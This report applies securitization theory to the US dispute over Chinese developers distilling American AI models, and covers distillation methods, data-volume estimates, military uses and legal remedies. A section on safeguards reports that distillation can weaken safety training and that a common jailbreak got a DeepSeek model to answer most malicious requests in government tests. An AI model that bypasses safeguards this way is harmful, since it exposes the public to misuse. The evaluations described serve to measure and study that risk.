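# Securitization of AI competition and its consequences for safety governance

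## What does it mean to securitize a commercial dispute?

American AI companies sell access to their models, and some Chinese developers have used the models' outputs to train models of their own. The companies' terms of service forbid this. It once looked like an ordinary breach of contract, to which a supplier can respond by closing the customer's account or suing. Since early 2026, the companies and the US government have described the same conduct as a threat to national security. Scholars of international relations call this kind of change securitization, the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies measures outside normal politics.

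The dispute is over distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distil their own models, so the objection is only to unauthorized distillation, which breaks the provider's terms. US officials call this "adversarial distillation", and companies call it "distillation attacks". Both terms presuppose that whoever does it is an enemy, which is the point in dispute.

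Most of the complaints concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Customers usually access these models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. Because customers receive only the model's answers, not the model itself, the provider can monitor them and cut them off. The provider of an open-weight model cannot do this, because anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters.

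Governments can also restrict access through export controls, which require a licence to supply certain goods, technology or computing power abroad. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may receive controlled goods and technology only under licence. Both tools are older than the dispute over distillation, and both are part of security law rather than contract law.

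### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, members of what became known as the Copenhagen School, gave securitization theory its standard form in *Security* (1998). At the time, traditional security scholars studied only political and military matters, while others wanted to add the economy, society and the environment. *Security* supported the wider agenda on the ground that security is a particular type of politics that can apply to almost any subject.

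They started from the philosopher John Austin's observation that some sentences change the world instead of describing it. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives two of his examples, saying "I do" at a wedding and naming a ship. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* had already applied this idea to security in 1995. On his account, a state official who says "security" moves a development into a special area and claims the right to use whatever means are necessary to block it.

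The process begins with a securitizing actor, the person or body that declares the threat. Wæver had state elites in mind, but the 1998 book left the role open to others, and in a commercial dispute the first speaker may well be a company. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, would narrow the role again. She reserves the term "securitizing move" for those who can act on the threat or order others to act, and says a pressure group that wants the government to step in makes a "securitizing request". In the looser and more common usage, both are securitizing moves, because each presents something as a threat to survival and asks for urgent measures. Floyd's distinction does reflect a real difference in power, though, since a company can close accounts but cannot put anyone on the Entity List.

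The speaker then has to name a referent object, the thing that supposedly needs protection. For Wæver this was the state, and he set a demanding test: the challenge must determine whether the state is "to be or not to be" as a sovereign unit. Later writers have accepted referent objects ranging from single individuals to humanity. A commercial dispute cannot become a security issue until its referent object changes. Lost revenue threatens, at most, the survival of the company that loses it, but a speaker can plausibly tie a nation's survival to its lead in a technology with military uses.

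The danger must also be existential. Wæver reasoned that some problems would "alter the premises for all other questions". If a state loses its independence, its policies on schools or taxes no longer matter, so it has to deal with a threat to its independence before anything else. A speaker who persuades people that a problem is of this kind also persuades them that there is no time for the usual bargaining.

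The speaker must persuade an audience, meaning the people who have to accept the move, such as legislators, courts, allies or the public. The speaker wants their consent to extraordinary measures, which are actions that normal rules would not allow and that the speaker justifies by the threat. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* takes its examples from the War on Terror: the Guantánamo Bay detention camp, torture and secretive drone strikes. Nothing in a dispute over AI models closely resembles these cases, so a reader who took them as the standard would conclude that nobody has securitized such a dispute.

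Floyd offers a more usable standard for liberal democracies, where governments rarely suspend the law. She counts a measure as exceptional if the legislature passes new laws to deal with the threat, the government receives emergency powers, or officials apply existing security or emergency machinery to a problem it has not handled before. Anything possible under existing non-emergency law is ordinary, such as a lawsuit for breach of contract. Putting a company on the Entity List for distilling a model would be exceptional because, although the list has existed for decades, using it against distillation would be new.

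A securitizing move is only an attempt to securitize an issue. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, under which securitization is a successful speech act through which a political community comes to share the view that something threatens the survival of a thing it values, making it possible to call for urgent and exceptional measures. The 1998 book is less consistent. Floyd shows that one passage lists emergency action and "breaking free of rules" among the components of securitization, while another requires only that the argument gain enough resonance to make such measures legitimate. She reconciles the passages by distinguishing three stages: the move, the acceptance that makes an issue securitized, and the measures that make the securitization "successful". If a government agreed that distillation endangers the nation but then did nothing, the issue would be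 securitized, but the securitization would not be "successful".

Using security vocabulary is not in itself a securitizing move. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how thoroughly the large AI companies adopted national security language when the US government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that policies for "technological dynamism and open markets" best serve the country's economic and national security interests. Amazon named no enemy in that sentence and was asking for ordinary economic policy. The article warns about the cumulative effect of such language, because once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, choices that have several legitimate answers become yes-or-no questions of survival.

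Desecuritization is the reverse process, in which an issue returns from security treatment to ordinary politics, law or commerce. Wæver preferred desecuritization, under the slogan "less security, more politics", and his model was the European détente of the 1970s and 1980s. Western governments tried to reassure the communist regimes of Eastern Europe about their survival, so that those regimes would have less excuse to treat every contact with the West as subversion.

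*Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) sorts the cases of desecuritization that scholars have studied into four forms. People may stop discussing an issue in security terms while the larger conflict remains, as under détente. They may replace one threat with another. They may resolve the underlying danger and return the issue to open political debate. Or they may silence the issue, which can leave those at risk unheard. A licensing agreement between an American company and a Chinese developer might belong to the first form, since it would settle the terms of access but leave the rivalry between the two countries unchanged. Announcing that distillation is no longer a threat would not be enough to desecuritize it, because the announcement still treats the matter as a question of threats.

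Securitization on a scale above the nation is called macrosecuritization, and in the case of AI the referent object is humanity. The best-known AI example is a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that appeals of this kind rise above national rivalry. No authority acts for humanity as a whole, so some particular state or elite will decide what protecting humanity requires, and it may pass off its own interests as everyone's. The political scientist Nathan Sears found a different obstacle in the great powers, which tend to put their own security first.

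### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Some talk of danger differs from the form that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde described. Olaf Corry's 2012 article on climate change, *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguishes threats from risks. A threat is a direct cause of harm, like an army at the border, while a risk is a condition that makes harm possible, like a weak flood defence. People who see a threat want to stop an enemy, whereas people who see a risk want lasting precautions, even if there is no enemy. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapts a later version of this scheme to American texts on AI, with normal politics as a third category.

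| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | An enemy or force that will directly harm something of value | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that government can measure and adjust |
| What the speaker wants | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance between competing goods |
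| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs and compromise |
| AI example | Report of the National Security Commission on AI | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | A 2024 State Department statement on AI |

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised the president and Congress, and its report treats AI as a strategic asset in a contest with China. Biden's order also invoked national security, but it dealt with dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure that would exist regardless of the adversary. It relied on standards, testing and reporting. The State Department statement describes no hostile party and nothing that needs saving.

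The boundaries are less firm than they look in a table. Biden's order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and their test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that regulators ask for similar things in aviation and pharmaceuticals, so normal politics could have produced the same rule. But the administration based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. A modest precaution therefore rested on a security power, and it would probably count as exceptional under Floyd's definition. Floyd also has a more basic objection to the whole scheme, because she sees no good reason for a scholar to classify a policy as "risk" when the officials responsible regard it as security policy.

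Even so, the distinction is useful for the distillation dispute, because all three descriptions fit the same facts. One speaker can say that a hostile state is stripping the United States of a decisive advantage. Another can say that copied models may lack the originals' safeguards, which raises the chance of misuse by anyone. A third can treat it as a question of what customers may do with answers they have paid for, and at what price. The first points towards sanctions, the second towards safety standards for American and Chinese models alike, and the third towards contracts and perhaps new intellectual property rules.

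### Disputes within the theory

Scholars disagree about how much securitization depends on words. For Wæver, the declaration is the decisive event. *'Securitization' revisited*, a survey of the field, sets out Thierry Balzacq's much broader definition of securitization as an assemblage of practices in which metaphors, analogies, emotions and policy tools act together on an audience in a particular context. On this view, the same sentence can succeed in one setting and sound absurd in another.

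Others go further and look mainly at routines. Didier Bigo studied police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, whose daily work brought migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking under one security heading. Balzacq similarly found that as officials connected European Union databases built for different purposes, some of the staff who used them in effect became security professionals. Tugba Basaran showed that governments used quite ordinary legislation to set up airport waiting zones, which look like an exception to normal legal protection.

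These studies suggest that securitization can happen without a dramatic turning point. If an AI company began to check its customers' nationality and report suspicious accounts to the authorities, it might be treating its customers as potential enemies even though no one had made a speech about survival. The studies also weaken the assumption that ordinary law is the opposite of securitization, since Basaran's airport example suggests that a government can take exceptional measures through ordinary law.

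It is harder to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim, and the founders of the theory did not solve this problem. They wrote of "resonance", which nobody knows how to measure. One proposal is to look for a change in policy, but policies change by degrees, and it is unclear how much change is enough. Mark Salter looks for new executive powers. Floyd replies that a government may have wanted those powers anyway. Her objection is strong in the case of AI because the United States was already restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, well before the present complaints about distillation. A new chip rule in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence, by itself, that an audience had accepted those complaints as a security claim.

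Her own test has three parts: someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, that actor or a subordinate then changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by reference to the same threat. A researcher can check each part against documents. But the test leaves out the audience, which is a serious drawback for a commercial dispute, because much of what one wants to know is whether courts, allies and customers go along with the claim. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, gives an example from hardware. American officials have presented Europe's reliance on Chinese AI equipment as a security threat, but European firms have their own commercial ties and experience of the products, and they may not be convinced.

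Paul Roe distinguishes between the moral support an audience can give and a formal mandate, such as a vote in the legislature. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support the invasion of Iraq, but Parliament agreed to it and the invasion went ahead. *'Securitization' revisited* uses the term "enabling audience" for the body whose consent empowers someone to act. The enabling audience for an export control may differ from the one for a new statute, but neither is the general public.

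The remaining dispute is whether the theory can be used to determine if a threat is real. In its original form it can't, because the Copenhagen School holds that an issue becomes a security issue when speaker and audience agree that it is one, whatever the objective facts. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw the practical conclusion that calling an issue securitized means somebody has persuasively portrayed it as a threat to survival, whether or not it is one.

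A government can securitize an issue whether or not the threat is real. George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Iraq held usable weapons of mass destruction, which it did not. A government that warns of an invading army is also making a securitizing move, even though the danger is real. Some grave problems may also be better left outside security politics. Wæver took this view of environmental damage. He thought it no less serious for being unintended, but he did not want to hand it over to institutions built for defence against enemies. Saying that the US government has securitized distillation therefore does not imply that the companies invented the problem.

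The speaker's motive does not show whether the claim is true either. Wæver warned that power holders can always try to securitize an issue to gain control over it, and Floyd separates securitizations that mainly benefit the thing in danger from those that mainly benefit the speaker. American AI companies stand to gain commercially if their government obstructs their Chinese competitors, which is a good reason to check their evidence. But a company can profit from a correct warning, and only technical evidence about what the Chinese developers took, and how much it helped them, can show whether this warning is correct.

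### Five tests for the distillation dispute

The theory leaves five things to establish about the dispute, and its critics have shown where the answers could mislead.

The first is who spoke, and in what order. If officials repeated what companies had told them, a dozen official statements may rest on one private investigation. If government agencies gathered their own evidence, the claim has a second source. The speaker's powers matter too, given Floyd's distinction between those who can only request action and those who can take it.

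Someone who complains about distillation may mean that it endangers a company's investment, the American lead in AI, military security, or the safety of anyone who might encounter a model without safeguards. These dangers call for different remedies. A speaker who switches between them depending on the audience has not yet made a case for any of them.

Whether the claim was accepted is a separate question for Congress, the executive, the courts, allied governments and the public, because each can give or withhold something different. A statute or a licence requirement is stronger evidence of acceptance than a sympathetic hearing.

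The measures that followed count as results of the claim only if those who adopted them gave distillation as the reason. Timing is a useful check, because a restriction that officials had already planned, or that repeats an earlier one under a new justification, is better evidence of the existing rivalry with China than of the new argument's influence.

The last test is whether ordinary law could have protected the companies as well as the extraordinary measures. Providers can close accounts and sue for breach of contract, and the law on trade secrets or computer misuse may cover some of the conduct. If these remedies would have worked equally well, the extraordinary measures need some other explanation. But the remedies might well have failed, since a judgment from a California court is hard to enforce against a developer in Hangzhou. That would strengthen the case for government action,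 but not necessarily under security law, because a legislature could instead amend commercial law to close the gap.

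## What is distillation, and what do Chinese developers gain from it?

Distillation began as a way for companies to make their own models cheaper to run. In image and speech recognition, the most accurate system was often one very large network, or the average of several, and it cost too much to offer to millions of users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean addressed this problem at Google in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) by using the large model, now usually called the teacher, to train a small one, the student.

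Ordinary training gives the student only the right answer to each example, whereas the teacher's output assigns a probability to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A good image classifier will hardly ever mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. These small probabilities show how the teacher generalises, and a student that learns them can often be trained on much less data.

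The trouble is that the probabilities are so small that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a setting called the temperature, *T*. A network first computes a score for each answer *i*, called the logit *z<sub>i</sub>*, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the logits are 10 for a car, 4 for a garbage truck and 1 for a carrot. At the normal temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%. At a temperature of 5, they are 68%, 21% and 11%, so the student can also learn from the order of the wrong answers.

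The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and goes back to 1 afterwards. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, has two parts:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i(T)\log q_i(T)\Big) + \lambda\,\big(-\log q_c(1)\big)$$

*p<sub>i</sub>*(*T*) is the teacher's probability for answer *i* at temperature *T*, *q<sub>i</sub>*(*T*) is the student's probability for the same answer, and *c* is the correct answer. The first part is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, and the second is smallest when the student is certain of the correct answer. The weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts, and low values generally worked best.

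The factor *T*² keeps the balance between the two parts of the loss roughly constant when the temperature changes. Training adjusts the student using gradients, which measure how the loss responds to each logit. At high temperatures, the gradients from the first part shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*T*². One factor of 1/*T* comes from dividing the logits by *T*, and the other arises because the two sets of probabilities move closer together as both flatten.

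Hinton and colleagues tested the method on a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained alone made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits contained enough information about what a 3 looks like.

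### What a customer can copy

A language model also computes probabilities, one for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. But the provider normally sends the customer only the finished text. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, on his site Interconnects, that this makes the original method impossible through an API. Customers do something simpler. They collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them:

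$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In this formula *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer, and *q* is the student's probability for that token, given everything before it. This is the usual loss for training a language model on text, but here another model wrote the text. Researchers call such text synthetic data, and Lambert considers it arguably the most useful everyday tool for improving a model.

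The student no longer learns which other words were almost as likely, so its gains depend heavily on how much of its working the teacher writes down. *The Distillation Game* (2026) used worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. On grade-school maths problems, the small model got 0.8% right before training, 3.4% after training on questions and bare answers, and 52% to 55% after training on worked solutions. On a harder set, it got 11% after training on bare answers and only 12% to 16% after training on worked solutions. A student this weak may gain a lot from just learning how to set out an answer, so the first result probably overstates what a strong Chinese model would gain.

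Providers therefore have a reason to hide reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine defence configurations on three benchmarks, and only removing the traces made a substantial difference. This made distillation less than half as effective on maths but hardly affected it on the other subjects. OpenAI does not show full traces by default, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing them.

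Copied text can enter at several stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct solution. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how an outside model can help with all three stages. Such a model can write example answers for fine-tuning, remove errors from existing data, invent tasks for reinforcement learning, and grade the attempts.

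Reinforcement learning also limits what copying can do, because the student has to learn from its own attempts, and producing them takes most of the computing power. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that outside graders add much, arguing that grading is messy and that Chinese labs could not afford to use the strongest American models for it. Good examples from another model help at first, because a student that never solves a problem has no success to build on, but they are not essential. In 2025, DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, showed that reinforcement learning could produce reasoning in a pretrained model without such examples, though less efficiently.

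Developers outside China also use these techniques. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) found that developers widely used distillation in the later stages of training that year's frontier models, and Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones.

### A worked estimate

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens of output, the total would be 32 billion tokens, which would have cost $480,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million output tokens.

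Whether that is a lot of text depends on the comparison. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. With Chinese translations, these became 10,750 examples for training Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By contrast, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) describes pretraining collections of several trillion words. The table is based on assumed sizes of 2,000 tokens per Shanghai example and ten trillion tokens per pretraining collection.

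| Body of text | Tokens | Compared with 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong examples | About 21.5 million | 1,500 times smaller |
| DeepSeek R1's fine-tuning data, as estimated by Epoch AI | 6.4 billion | 5 times smaller |
| Fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an American open model | 20 billion | Somewhat smaller |
| The 16 million exchanges at 2,000 tokens each | 32 billion | – |
| The same exchanges at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, as Lambert assumes | 150 to 400 billion | 5 to 12 times larger |
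| Pretraining collection | 10 trillion | 300 times larger |

The copied text amounts to about 0.3% of the assumed pretraining data, so it could not have replaced pretraining. It could have supplied enough text for several complete fine-tuning sets, for less than half a million dollars. If the exchanges were as long as Lambert suggests, the output would have cost about $2 million to $6 million, which is still little for a company that trains large models.

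The sum does not show how much any model improved. Some exchanges will have produced a grade rather than an answer to train on, and a careful developer discards many answers. Lambert reports many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. The price also does not measure what the developers gained, because they were in effect renting computing power that they did not have. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined.

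The total was also split very unevenly. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. CNAS argues that even a third of the tokens would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude", but on Lambert's figures, which CNAS uses, a third is 8 to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. DeepSeek's actual share would have been at most about 4 billion tokens, fewer than the 6.4 billion in R1's fine-tuning data. Lambert expected this share to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, but thought the larger volumes could meaningfully improve the later training of MiniMax's and Moonshot's models.

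### How much of China's progress does it explain?

US officials attribute more of Chinese developers' progress to distillation than the public evidence supports. One official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous, and both sides have a stake in how much credit distillation gets.

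For the same article, published in November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The documents show that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Alibaba researchers, for example, used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model. In government documents, officials encourage distillation as a cheap way to bring AI into factories, but they do not tell companies to distil American models.

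This is good evidence that the practice is common, but much weaker evidence of how large the benefit is, which patents and job advertisements cannot measure. The Shanghai study did measure it, with mixed results. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter maths model on o1's solutions. It solved 13 of 30 problems from a difficult American competition, against 12 for OpenAI's o1-preview. That is a lead of only one problem, OpenAI's o1-mini solved 21, and the results table does not give the Chinese model's score before training. In the separate experiment with 10,750 examples, the student model picked up a way of answering, but not more knowledge. Its score on one test of general answers rose from 77.2% to 87.2%, while its score on a test of factual accuracy in Chinese fell from 69.1% to 62.7%.

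*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) cites tests in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave its name as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. These answers suggest that the training data included text from American models. The developers could have collected that text from the public web, where people have posted a great deal of chatbot output, rather than through an API.

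The best argument that distillation matters a great deal is that the developers keep doing it. CNAS reasons that competent companies in a harsh market would be unlikely to go to this trouble if it didn't help them. It also notes that China has no developed industry supplying expert training data, as Scale AI and other firms do in America. The newsletter Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs, confirms the shortage but draws a different conclusion. It says that independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distil because they lack data, whereas labs inside large technology companies can get data from their parents' businesses. If American companies blocked distillation entirely, it argues, the independent labs would suffer a temporary setback, and a Chinese data industry would probably grow to meet the demand.

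It is also unclear how much the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Two months later, the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released a model that CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found similar in overall capability to one OpenAI had released in December, which implies a gap of about six months. The tests differ, so small changes mean little, but the recent figures are close to the long-run average. A steady gap could result from either copying American models or doing good research.

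Independent evidence suggests that Chinese developers are good at research. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, credits Chinese labs with advances in model design and training that the whole industry now uses. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes the White House's claim that distilled models cannot match the originals, and gives the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. A distilled model that outperforms the original must have gained some of its ability from a source other than distillation.

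Nobody outside the companies can determine by experiment how much distillation helps Chinese models. According to CNAS, that would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models do best in coding and science, where copying may be easiest, but a developer with limited money would also choose to invest in those areas. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the Senate that distillation provides at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the primary factor. Lambert doesn't consider it crucial either. Their view is better supported, though it rests on how training works rather than on direct measurement.

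### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic told Reuters in July 2026 that distilled models may lose the original systems' safeguards. This could well happen. A provider trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, and may also run separate filters on its own computers. A distilled model learns from the original model's text, so it cannot copy the filters. It can learn to refuse, but only if its training examples include refusals, and a developer who wants maths and code has little reason to collect them.

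If the student already has safety training, distillation can weaken it. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. All its experiments used a light form of training that adds a small set of parameters to the model, and automated judges scored the answers. Huang and colleagues found only a slight drop in safety scores, from 94.3% to 93.0% across three tests, although the score on one test fell from 92% to 86.5%.

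Other results are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained models. On harmless prompts, the share of answers containing stereotypes rose from 4.9% to 10.5%. But in one kind of attack meant to extract private information, the leak rate fell from 96.5% to 49.7%. Distillation can weaken safeguards, but not always, and how much depends on the training data and the safeguard.

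The finished Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones in government tests. In September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's most secure model with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. The model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI was not a disinterested publisher, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes it, announced the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". But so large a difference is hard to attribute to presentation.

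Later Chinese models were less uniform. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even under a public jailbreak, and it answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, though more than American ones. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked for working software exploits without stating a malicious purpose. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use in its commercial service, but tested the American models with their filters on. Because of this difference, the results are a fair comparison of what users can obtain but a poor guide to what the models themselves learned.

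Moonshot's Kimi K3 also attempted offensive cyber work, and its safeguards did not stop it, according to a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026). It was less capable than the best American models, which gained full control of the target in an average of 20 out of 41 exploit tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. But it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, with no defenders present.

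None of these evaluations compared a distilled model with an otherwise identical one trained without distillation, so they cannot show whether distillation removed the safeguards or the developers put less effort into them. The difference between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's earlier models suggests that developers' effort matters.

CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist prompts designed to bypass them. This is also true of American open-weight models, so a model's origin makes little difference to the danger once its weights are published. Distillation adds to the danger only if it makes the published model more capable, and how much it contributes to capability is unresolved.

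### Do the capabilities reach the Chinese military?

Chinese military researchers have used the outputs of American models to train their own. Reuters documented this in July 2026 from more than 80 academic papers and patents, most of them collected by Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. In one paper, members of Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. Reuters says the unit handles military intelligence and cyber warfare, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles.

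The other documented cases are also modest. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a program that classifies social media posts. Cheung's footnote for this case gives the title of an unrelated paper, one of several apparent mismatches in the article, but Reuters says it verified the academic literature. A group at Xidian University worked with a police counterterrorism laboratory to improve a model using answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT.

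As far as Reuters reports, several of the more alarming examples involve no American teacher model. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that it could run on drones. The Academy of Military Sciences did the same with target recognition for simulated operations at sea. These papers show that the PLA finds distillation useful, but they are not evidence that anyone used American systems without authorization.

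A published paper also does not show that the military has deployed the technology. In an earlier review of military procurement records and patents, Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed, and it cautioned that a patent does not necessarily describe operational technology. But published papers may also understate what the military can do. Cheung estimates that Chinese journals publish research one to two years after the work is done, so the experiments involved models from 2023 and 2024, and the most sensitive projects may never be published. He still calls the role of Western models in China's AI development "not decisive".

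Most of the concern about frontier models depends on a longer chain of inference. CNAS points to Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan and has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on a DeepSeek model. Anthropic says that DeepSeek distilled Claude. To establish that the unit gained anything from Claude, someone would need to show that DeepSeek trained the unit's model on the copied answers, and that they gave it an ability that DeepSeek's own training had not. The public record contains no such evidence, and Anthropic attributed few exchanges to DeepSeek, so this is a weak example of a danger that may be real elsewhere.

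## How did AI companies turn breaches of their terms into a security claim?

An American AI company that catches a rival training on its model's outputs can close the rival's accounts, but suing is harder. Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley wrote in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that they knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms of use, although customers routinely broke those terms. They thought the companies had good reason not to sue.

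### What ordinary law offers

Copyright would be the most useful remedy, because it binds everyone and not only those who agreed to a contract. But US law protects only works with a human author, which rules out the language model and usually the person who types the prompt. According to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the US Copyright Office confirmed this on 29 January 2025 and rejected the argument that foreign distillation of American models called for a change in the law. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights it might have in the outputs to the user. Anthropic's do so only if the user complies with the terms, so a distiller might receive no rights, but Anthropic probably has none to withhold.

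Contract law looks more promising, since the terms plainly forbid the conduct and American courts usually hold people to online terms if they had reasonable notice of them. The main obstacle is preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and in 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim because it would have given the site a copyright owner's control over copying. Henderson and Lemley think an AI company suing over distillation would be in almost the same position.

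Other courts might disagree. In 1996 an appeals court in Chicago held that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to a copyright, and several courts still follow that ruling. The law is unsettled in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. In 2024 a judge there ruled against the social media company X, which had sued a firm for collecting public posts. The judge reasoned that X was trying to create a private copyright system. Terms that require customers to promise not to compete may also face antitrust challenges.

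Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A Chinese developer that bought Claude's answers from a reseller may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. Anthropic would also have to prove who acted, through which account, with what intent and with what measurable harm, as Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out. Distillers make this difficult by spreading their requests over many accounts.

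Trade secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, objects that anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. The law also permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by examining it. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* offers a good reply: a customer who takes a product apart studies something the maker chose to sell, whereas a distiller extracts abilities that the company deliberately kept on its own computers. Toner told the Senate that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

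Sokhansanj accepts that a trade secret claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained complete hidden reasoning traces, but sees no evidence that they have. Google and Anthropic have both reported attempts to obtain them. Google says it protected its traces, while Anthropic does not say whether the attempts on Claude succeeded.

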